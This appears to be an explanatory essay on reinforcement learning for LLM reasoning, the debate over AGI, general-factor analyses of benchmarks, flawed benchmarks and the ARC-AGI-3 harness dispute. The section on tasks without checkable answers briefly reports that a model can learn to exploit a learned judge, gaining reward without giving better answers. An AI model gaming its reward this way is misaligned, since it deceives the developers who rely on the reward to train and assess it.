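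The base model also solved nearly all the AIME problems that the RL-trained model solved. For two of these problems, the RL-trained model's answers were among those the base model was already likely to give. Six RL algorithms produced similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL makes good reasoning more frequent without creating new kinds of reasoning, unlike RL in Go and Atari. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

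### Replies and newer experiments

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would score 0.1% with one attempt and 64% with 1,024. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and they argue that it shows RL does promote correct reasoning.

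Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They read the base model's reasoning on school problems that it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The trained model had sound solutions for 23 of the 25 such problems it solved. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. Guessing can therefore explain only part of the result.

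The training method may account for some of the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that ordinary RL learns nothing from problems just beyond the model's ability, because every answer in a group fails. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then continued with RL. After three rounds, the average score at 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points above the base models' score, while ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5 points. This suggests that very little help can raise a base model's limit, but because the help came from a teacher, the result is weaker evidence about what trial and error can discover alone.

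Longer training may also matter. The ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training uncovered solution strategies that the base model lacked.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that RL could widen or narrow the range of problems the same model could solve. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems. After training, it did better on AIME 2024 with one attempt but worse with 1,024. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely managed, its score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Like the ProRL team, they found that RL tends to widen the range of solvable problems where the base model is weak.

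They also compared the methods the model used before and after RL, sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions both times. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method missing from the base model's 16. On one programming problem, all the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used binary search, which is much faster. RL may not have introduced that method, because if the base model used it 2% of the time, 16 answers would still miss it 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that changing how often an LLM uses each of its existing methods is enough to widen coverage.

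RL might add more by combining steps the model already knows. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model will solve it 60% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the full solution. RL could not start from this problem either, because the model would almost never succeed and earn a reward, just as a random agent would almost never book a flight. RL would first have to improve the steps on shorter problems.

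Two experiments suggest that this happens. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and build expressions with new structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

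In other tasks, RL often raised scores by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb. Alam and Rastogi (2025) found this in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* when they trained models to schedule activities and to find the longest increasing sequence of numbers in a list, where the numbers need not be adjacent.

Pre-training seems to determine much of what RL can achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess so that they could control both stages. A model's loss after pre-training predicted how well it would play after a given amount of RL, and models pre-trained on more tokens gained reward faster during RL. Guo and colleagues likewise credit R1-Zero's success partly to its base model, which was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. The training text also included some answers generated by OpenAI's models, which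 DeepSeek says it did not add deliberately.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes the view that RL turns rare successes into reliable ones, but warns that pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a base model can do. An LLM gives almost any text a tiny probability, so whether an ability was "already there" depends on how many attempts one allows. With a limit of about a thousand attempts, most of the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' account of short RL runs on mathematics. The results on combined problems and on tasks where the model was initially weak are good reasons not to extend that account to all RL. The models in these experiments were also far smaller than R1.

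This moderately supports the core claim, since pre-training evidently provides much of the ability that RL makes usable. It also somewhat supports Richard Sutton's worry that systems built on human text will stay close to that text, at least until longer training or better exploration takes them further.

### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for an RL counterpart to the pre-training scaling laws. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solved as training went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

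$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $C$ is the compute used so far, and $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

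Dario Amodei gave Patel a more optimistic description. He said that performance on mathematics contests is log-linear in the length of training, meaning that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of RL tasks. He gave no figures. The two descriptions can look identical for a long time. With invented values of 20% for the starting score, 60% for the ceiling, 10,000 GPU-hours for the midpoint and $B = 1$, they compare as follows:

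| GPU-hours | S-shaped curve | Log-linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 72.7% |

Someone who stopped at 100,000 hours could not tell which formula was right. Cheng and colleagues ran into this problem with real data, when both formulas fitted their first 200 training steps almost perfectly. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

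In Khatri and colleagues' formula, the ceiling at which scores level off applies only to a particular model, training method and set of problems. Doing one part of the computation with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it. A company whose RL run levels off can therefore change the set-up and continue, but the next ceiling may not be much higher.

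The philosopher Toby Ord has raised cost as an objection to scaling RL. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, only 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training. Using ten times as much RL would add about a third to total training compute. The next tenfold increase would multiply the total by 3.5, and the one after that by 8. If each increase raised scores by only the same number of points as the last, improving models through RL would soon become very expensive. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1, so developers have already made some of the increases that add little to the total.

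Better pre-training can reduce the amount of RL compute needed. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the RL compute. In the chess experiments, models with more pre-training also improved faster. Neither result removes the objection, because larger models and extra pre-training also cost money.

### Beyond answers that a program can check

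A program can check an equation or run code, but it cannot reliably tell whether a novel is good. For tasks that a program cannot check, DeepSeek used learned judges, as in RL from human feedback. Guo and colleagues warn that an LLM can learn to exploit such a judge, earning a high reward without giving a better answer. They therefore used these rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of RL. David Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience" proposes measurable effects in the world as another source of reward, but measuring the effects of a business plan or a scientific theory is slow and expensive.

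Such rewards would matter less if practice on checkable tasks also improved everything else. R1's intermediate versions provide some evidence. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are tests in which another LLM judges answers to general requests:

| RL stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly reasoning tasks | 59.0 → 74.0 | 50.1 → 55.8 | 77.0 → 73.2 |
| Reasoning and general tasks, with learned judges | 78.1 → 79.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

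DeepSeek's training on reasoning greatly improved the model's mathematics scores but had little consistent effect on its scores for general requests. Scores for general requests rose sharply only when DeepSeek directly rewarded the model for handling them well.

Checkable skills transfer to each other more easily. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared several kinds of RL on the same base model, which scored 71.6% on a standard mathematics test. RL on mathematics problems raised this to 79.8%. RL on ordinary chat requests, scored by a learned judge without correct answers to compare against, raised it to 79.2%. The two also improved programming by about the same amount. The quality of open-ended answers depended much more on the kind of RL. If RL on chat improves mathematics almost as much as RL on mathematics does, RL is probably drawing out mathematical ability more than teaching it,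 which fits Yue and colleagues' view.

Cheng and colleagues found less consistent transfer, and success on the training tasks poorly predicted performance on other tasks. After RL on the same mathematics problems, the performance of their Qwen and Gemma models moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". His one remaining doubt, even over the long term, is about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR gene editing, or writing a novel. Patel objected that so much emphasis on checkable tasks suggests weak generalisation, since people get better at both checkable and uncheckable tasks. Amodei expects this generalisation to grow as RL moves from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, as he remembers happening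 from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Public experiments have hardly tested this prediction. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to their mathematics training, which improved programming but did not help on every other task. Their mixture of two subjects with checkable answers is much narrower than the one Amodei describes. Anthropic has not published a comparison of models trained on narrow and broad mixtures.

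## Broad tests, and the inference from scores to general intelligence

If practice on some tasks makes an LLM better at others, the gains should appear in tests that cover many subjects. Since 2023, several research groups have concluded from such tests that LLMs already have some form of general intelligence. Their critics accept most of the scores but doubt that a high score predicts how well a model will do on tasks outside the test.

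### Microsoft's experiments with GPT-4

Researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, worked with an early version of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. They described their experiments that month in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023). They did not know whether the training data included answers to standard tests, so they made up unusual tasks and asked follow-up questions instead.

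One task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top. Another task was to draw a unicorn by writing code for a drawing program. The researchers then deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which required working out which lines drew the head. GPT-4 did worse at tasks that required planning ahead, and it kept no memory between conversations. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

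Critics objected to how the team chose its examples. Made-up tasks guard against memorised answers, but readers who see mainly the striking successes can't work out a failure rate. The team admitted that its approach was informal. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the work, because OpenAI kept the training data secret and the version it released had gone through further training.

Memorisation was a problem with GPT-4. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He gave it easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten that dated from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. This is contamination, where a test measures memory because its questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Contamination can't explain all the results in the Microsoft paper, which also used programming problems newer than the training data and found that GPT-4 solved more than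 a third of them at the first attempt. The paper is good evidence that GPT-4 could do many kinds of task, though not of how reliably it did them.

### Two arguments that AGI has arrived

Later in 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig drew the bolder conclusion, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the models of the day were already AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, the slow and unreliable 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In their view, LLMs were already general in five ways: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they handle, the languages they use, and their ability to take instructions. The last is the most important to the argument, because in-context learning lets a user set a task that the designers never imagined.

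The essay divides critics into two groups. Some say that a system must be built in a particular way, for example with explicit symbols, to count as intelligent. The essay rejects this because passing a good test should be enough. Others predict that neural networks will fail, but a network that passes a good test would prove them wrong.

Much then depends on how the test is constructed, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that many tests are poor. A person who passes a law exam can usually handle related questions and tasks. But a developer may have tuned a model to the exact kinds of question in the exam, so an employer can infer much less from its passing.

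In February 2026, *Nature* published a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, which made the case again with much stronger models. As readers quote it beneath Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an item on a philosophy news site, the Comment starts from a common definition: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do." Erika Johnson, writing for the university where the four did this work, describes three levels of evidence:

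| Level | Examples | Do frontier LLMs reach it, according to the Comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy, adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | No, but very few people do |

An experiment by other researchers at the same university provides evidence for the first level. Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real people as human. The third level is not a requirement, because almost nobody would count as intelligent if it were.

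Chen and his co-authors think no single test settles whether a system has general intelligence. They point out that people infer one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and that the evidence accumulates. They make an inference to the best explanation, arguing that general intelligence would explain all the results together better than any rival account.

### What a pass is worth

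Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on the Daily Nous item, accepts this form of inference but says it must use everything we know, including how the system came about. An invented example shows how much a system's origin can matter. Suppose 95% of people with a lawyer's general competence pass an exam, and only 5% of people without it do. If a candidate has an even chance of being competent, a pass raises that probability to 95%. Now suppose a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar questions, so that it would pass 60% of the time even without the general competence. A pass then raises the probability from 50% to only 61%.

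Ten passes in ten different fields, each providing evidence this weak, would together bring it to 99% if the passes were independent. If the developer prepared the model for all ten exams in the same way, the tenth pass adds little evidence beyond the first.

Maudlin also uses the old philosophical example of a look-up table that holds a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It would behave perfectly without understanding anything. He concedes that such a table would be bigger than the visible universe, and uses it only to show that behaviour and intelligence are different things, which seems right. But LLMs are far too small to be look-up tables, and researchers can look inside them. Experiments such as Anthropic's swap of "spider" for "ant" provide the kind of extra information Maudlin asks for, and they suggest that LLMs do more than recall stored answers.

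The Comment also responds to objections that no test score could answer. Critics say that LLMs need far more examples than children do, and it replies that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year. Critics also object that LLMs wait for a user to set them a task and that they have no bodies. The Comment replies that the Oracle of Delphi also waited to be asked, and that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

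Some of these replies fit badly with the opening definition. Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that people do some cognitive tasks with their bodies, so the Comment first measures intelligence by what humans do and then calls it a bias to expect a system to do all of it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, similarly argues that the Comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. The chess comparison also covers only the finished skill, though the difference between learning in one year and in ten would matter a lot to an employer who needs someone to learn a new game quickly.

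### The reply in *Nature*

*Nature* later published a short response by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that the Comment reaches its conclusion by redefining AGI. The term used to require flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they think people now apply it to success on known tests. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, is also one of the many co-authors of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

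Their most useful evidence comes from cases where models reached the right answer in the wrong way. They cite medical tests in which models stayed accurate after researchers removed information needed for the diagnosis, yet became unstable after small changes to the questions. In another experiment, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers.

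The economic evidence is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and 2023 studies of workplace automation. Those studies predate the models that Chen and his co-authors discuss, and productivity also depends on how quickly firms reorganise their work. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs of people, including ones they had never seen. The pigeons could do nothing else with this skill, while a single LLM can write a contract, correct a program and explain a joke. The analogy does show why a good test must check whether a skill transfers to a new setting.

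Much of this disagreement is about the definition of general intelligence. No experiment on a model can establish whether a general intelligence has to act unprompted, learn from few examples, have a body or think as people do. Chen and his co-authors say it needs none of these. Other parts of the disagreement are factual, and researchers can settle them by testing each model. They can measure how far accuracy falls when questions are reworded, whether confidence drops when the evidence is weak, and whether success on published problems predicts success on new ones. A reader could accept every factual claim in the reply and still call LLMs generally intelligent by the Comment's definition, as long as their failures were no worse than ordinary people's.

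### What psychologists mean by a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a single general factor, $g$. In the simplest version, person $i$'s standardised score on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on the general factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything peculiar to that person and test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Take three tests with invented loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for history:

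| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| History | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

A researcher estimates the loadings from a table like this. The average of their squares, here 65%, is the share of the total variation in scores that the general factor accounts for. In people, this share is usually 40 to 50%.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) applied the method to LLMs in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took test results from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591 of 3,862 models. All 12 tests correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the differences in the models' scores.

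The battery was narrow, with nine of the 12 tests coming from MMLU and none measuring vision, memory or speed. The filter for duplicates relied largely on the models' names, so many of the 591 models may still have been variants of the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning skill acquired through training on similar material.

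Even a perfect general factor would not show that any model had reached AGI. The factor describes differences across a group of models, so a group made up entirely of weak models could have a very strong factor. Half of the models in the study had about 7 billion parameters or fewer.

### Did the general factor rise and fall?

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asks whether the factor has changed as models improved. He collected scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because developers stop reporting results on old tests and early models were never tested on the new ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his core tests, which covered general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

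He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation in scores as possible. The first component captured 90%. Later models tend to be better at everything, which inflates this figure. When he subtracted from each score the value expected from the model's release date, the share fell to 77%.

That is higher than Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%, but the two methods calculate the percentage differently. In the invented table above, for example, the general factor accounts for 65% and the first principal component for 76%. The average correlations are easier to compare and are almost the same, at 0.71 in Krakauer's data after the adjustment and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's.

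The rise and fall in his title comes from splitting the models by release date and repeating the analysis on four tests:

| Released | Models | Share captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that every laboratory relied on scaling until early 2024, so all abilities rose together, and that models then began to specialise in reasoning or in using tools. This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, and he calls the last result descriptive. None of his significance tests confirmed a second factor. The correlations may also have fallen because the best models were near full marks on several of the tests by late 2024. When every model scores between 90 and 95, the remaining differences are largely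 noise.

He also reports that skills trade off against each other once the general factor is removed, because seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this negative correlation follows from the arithmetic. All five tests have nearly equal weight in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern among the correlations may still be meaningful, for example that competition mathematics remains positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with programming.

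### Why unrelated skills can rise together

Children with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age. LLM scores could be correlated in the same way. Suppose a model's knowledge of history, its programming and its arithmetic relied on entirely separate parts of the network. A developer with more money would buy a bigger network and more text, and all three would improve. Invented scores for three models might be:

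| Model | History | Programming | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Medium | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Large | 80 | 75 | 70 |

The correlations are close to 1, although no skill helps any other. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, with most of the gain below 10 billion parameters. The correlation was 0.54, so size explains between a quarter and a third of the differences. The quantity and quality of the training data probably explain much of the rest, but they did not have those data for enough models. Krakauer adds that LLMs train on overlapping text and that laboratories aim their work at the same well-known tests. His adjustment for release date can't remove these influences, because a small model and a huge one may come out in the same month.

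Intervening on a model is more informative than comparing correlations. If training a model on mathematics alone improves its programming, the two skills must have something in common, whatever causes scores to correlate across models. In the RL experiments described earlier, such transfer occurred between skills with checkable answers, and much less elsewhere. The general factor is compatible with the core claim but is not strong evidence for it.

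### A profile instead of a total

Hendrycks and colleagues grade the ten abilities in their definition separately, out of 10 points each:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
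| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, both of which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Reasoning and mathematics added another 13 points. The low score for retrieval has a different cause from the zero for storage. Both models recalled much of what they had learned in training, but they earned none of the points for not making things up.

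Storage is the ability to retain new information. The sample questions include "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" and a request to lay out a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week. Developers compensate for models' lack of storage by putting long records into the prompt or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail when a task takes weeks. But their framework grades performance, so it is not obvious why the score should stay at zero if a workaround let a model answer such questions reliably.

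In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the abilities equally, doubting that speed can bring a system with no lasting memory closer to general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that strength in one ability can't make up for a zero in another. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8, while the paper's geometric mean is 1.9.

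A zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so a result of 1.9 implies that the zero was replaced with a tiny number, about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give 18.8. The geometric mean should fall sharply when a critical ability is missing, but its exact value depends on this arbitrary choice. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total, which avoids the problem. Anyone can grade a newer model with their tasks, though graders may disagree. Their project page gives the same two totals as its examples.

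Breaking scores down by subject can still hide how a model fails, so Dhar and colleagues recommend also plotting success against difficulty. Suppose two models each solve half the problems in a test. One solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones, while the other solves half of each. A user can predict when the first model will fail, but must check every answer from the second.

### Tests that wear out

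Each of François Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The first set, ARC-AGI-1, remained difficult for AI systems for five years. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on most of the public practice puzzles, scored 87.5% at an estimated cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. By 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

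Reasoning models at first scored in single figures on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% in February 2026. Outsiders don't know how much the models were trained on similar puzzles, so they can't tell from these scores alone how high the models would rate on Chollet's measure.

Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, tests knowledge that few people have. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions to be too hard for the models of the time, none of which scored above 10% at its launch in January 2025. Google reported 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro a year later. Specialists also make mistakes on questions this hard. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology, so a model whose answers matched the research would lose marks on those questions.

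SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, contains 500 bug reports from open-source software. A model writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI paid programmers to vet the problems in 2024. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct fixes. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" that September.

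Suppose a report calls for a warning when someone enters an impossible date, but the hidden check also requires the original programmer's exact wording. A capable model that has never seen the repair writes a sensible warning and fails, while a weaker model that has memorized the repair passes. The audit's figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the test. If the checks for those problems rejected every repair that differed from the original, a flawless programmer could score at most 84%, and a model could score higher only through luck or memory. A rise from 85% to 90% might therefore reflect better recall, rather than the better programming that might explain a rise from 75% to 80%.

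Epoch AI tries to reduce its dependence on any one test by combining many of them in its Capabilities Index. The index treats the expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the test's difficulty and $a_b$ how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link them. On its figures, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

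The index is the best single record of how fast the models have improved, and it shows no sign of a plateau. It can't show that they have become general, because its formula gives each model a single capability score and so assumes a general factor. No point on the scale marks human ability either. The index also measures only what its tests cover, so a model that remembered nothing from one day to the next would lose no points for it unless some of the tests lasted longer than a day.

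## Language models tested on unfamiliar games

Most broad tests measure how well a model answers familiar kinds of question, while an unexplained game tests how quickly the player can learn. Researchers have therefore returned to games, now giving them to language models that weren't built to play them and observing what the models work out during play.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games from its own studio. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition.

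*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing moves until it acts. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what winning means, what the keys do or which object it controls. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan a route to it. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

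The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each completed level it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If people need 20 actions and the model needs 40, it gets $(20/40)^2$, or 25%. With 100 actions it would get 4%, and the foundation stops a model at about that point to save money. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count.

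Later levels also carry more weight. In an invented game with five levels, a model that completes three might score as follows:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Contribution to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 12 | 16 | 56% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 25 | Not completed | 0% | 0% |
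| 5 | 5/15 | 30 | Not completed | 0% | 0% |

The total score is 19.2%, although the model finished more than half the levels. A model can therefore score low despite a fair amount of partial success.

The foundation says that humans solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers solved each one, though a typical person would not solve them all. It paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, ten people to a game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. It sent the rest back to the developers, so the selection favours people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

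### Six months of scores

No model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The best score in the first reports was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the foundation revised the figures, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The top score then rose to 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

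ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept track of a game. The model wrote notes in a shorthand it invented, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It also listed which cell operated each control and the order in which it planned to use them. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote a small program for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

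Astra wrote a model of an unfamiliar world and corrected it when its predictions failed. This is hard to reconcile with Richard Sutton's view that an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. His other complaint still applies, because the LLM's weights did not change and everything it learned was in its notes and prompt.

### The harness dispute

On the day the foundation published the 62.7% score, it also published one of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The difference was the harness, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions.

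The dispute had begun in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most about the last 40 frames.

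OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI stood to gain from this result, but Chollet largely accepted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. The foundation now publishes scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management.

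| Model and games | Standard or official harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes Astra's near-perfect score to the software. Its best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

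The headline is overstated, though. Sol had similar help but scored only 38.3%, on games that the foundation considers easier. Astra also scored eight times as high as Sol in the plainer harness. A better memory greatly helped both models, but it could not have raised Sol's score to 99.9%.

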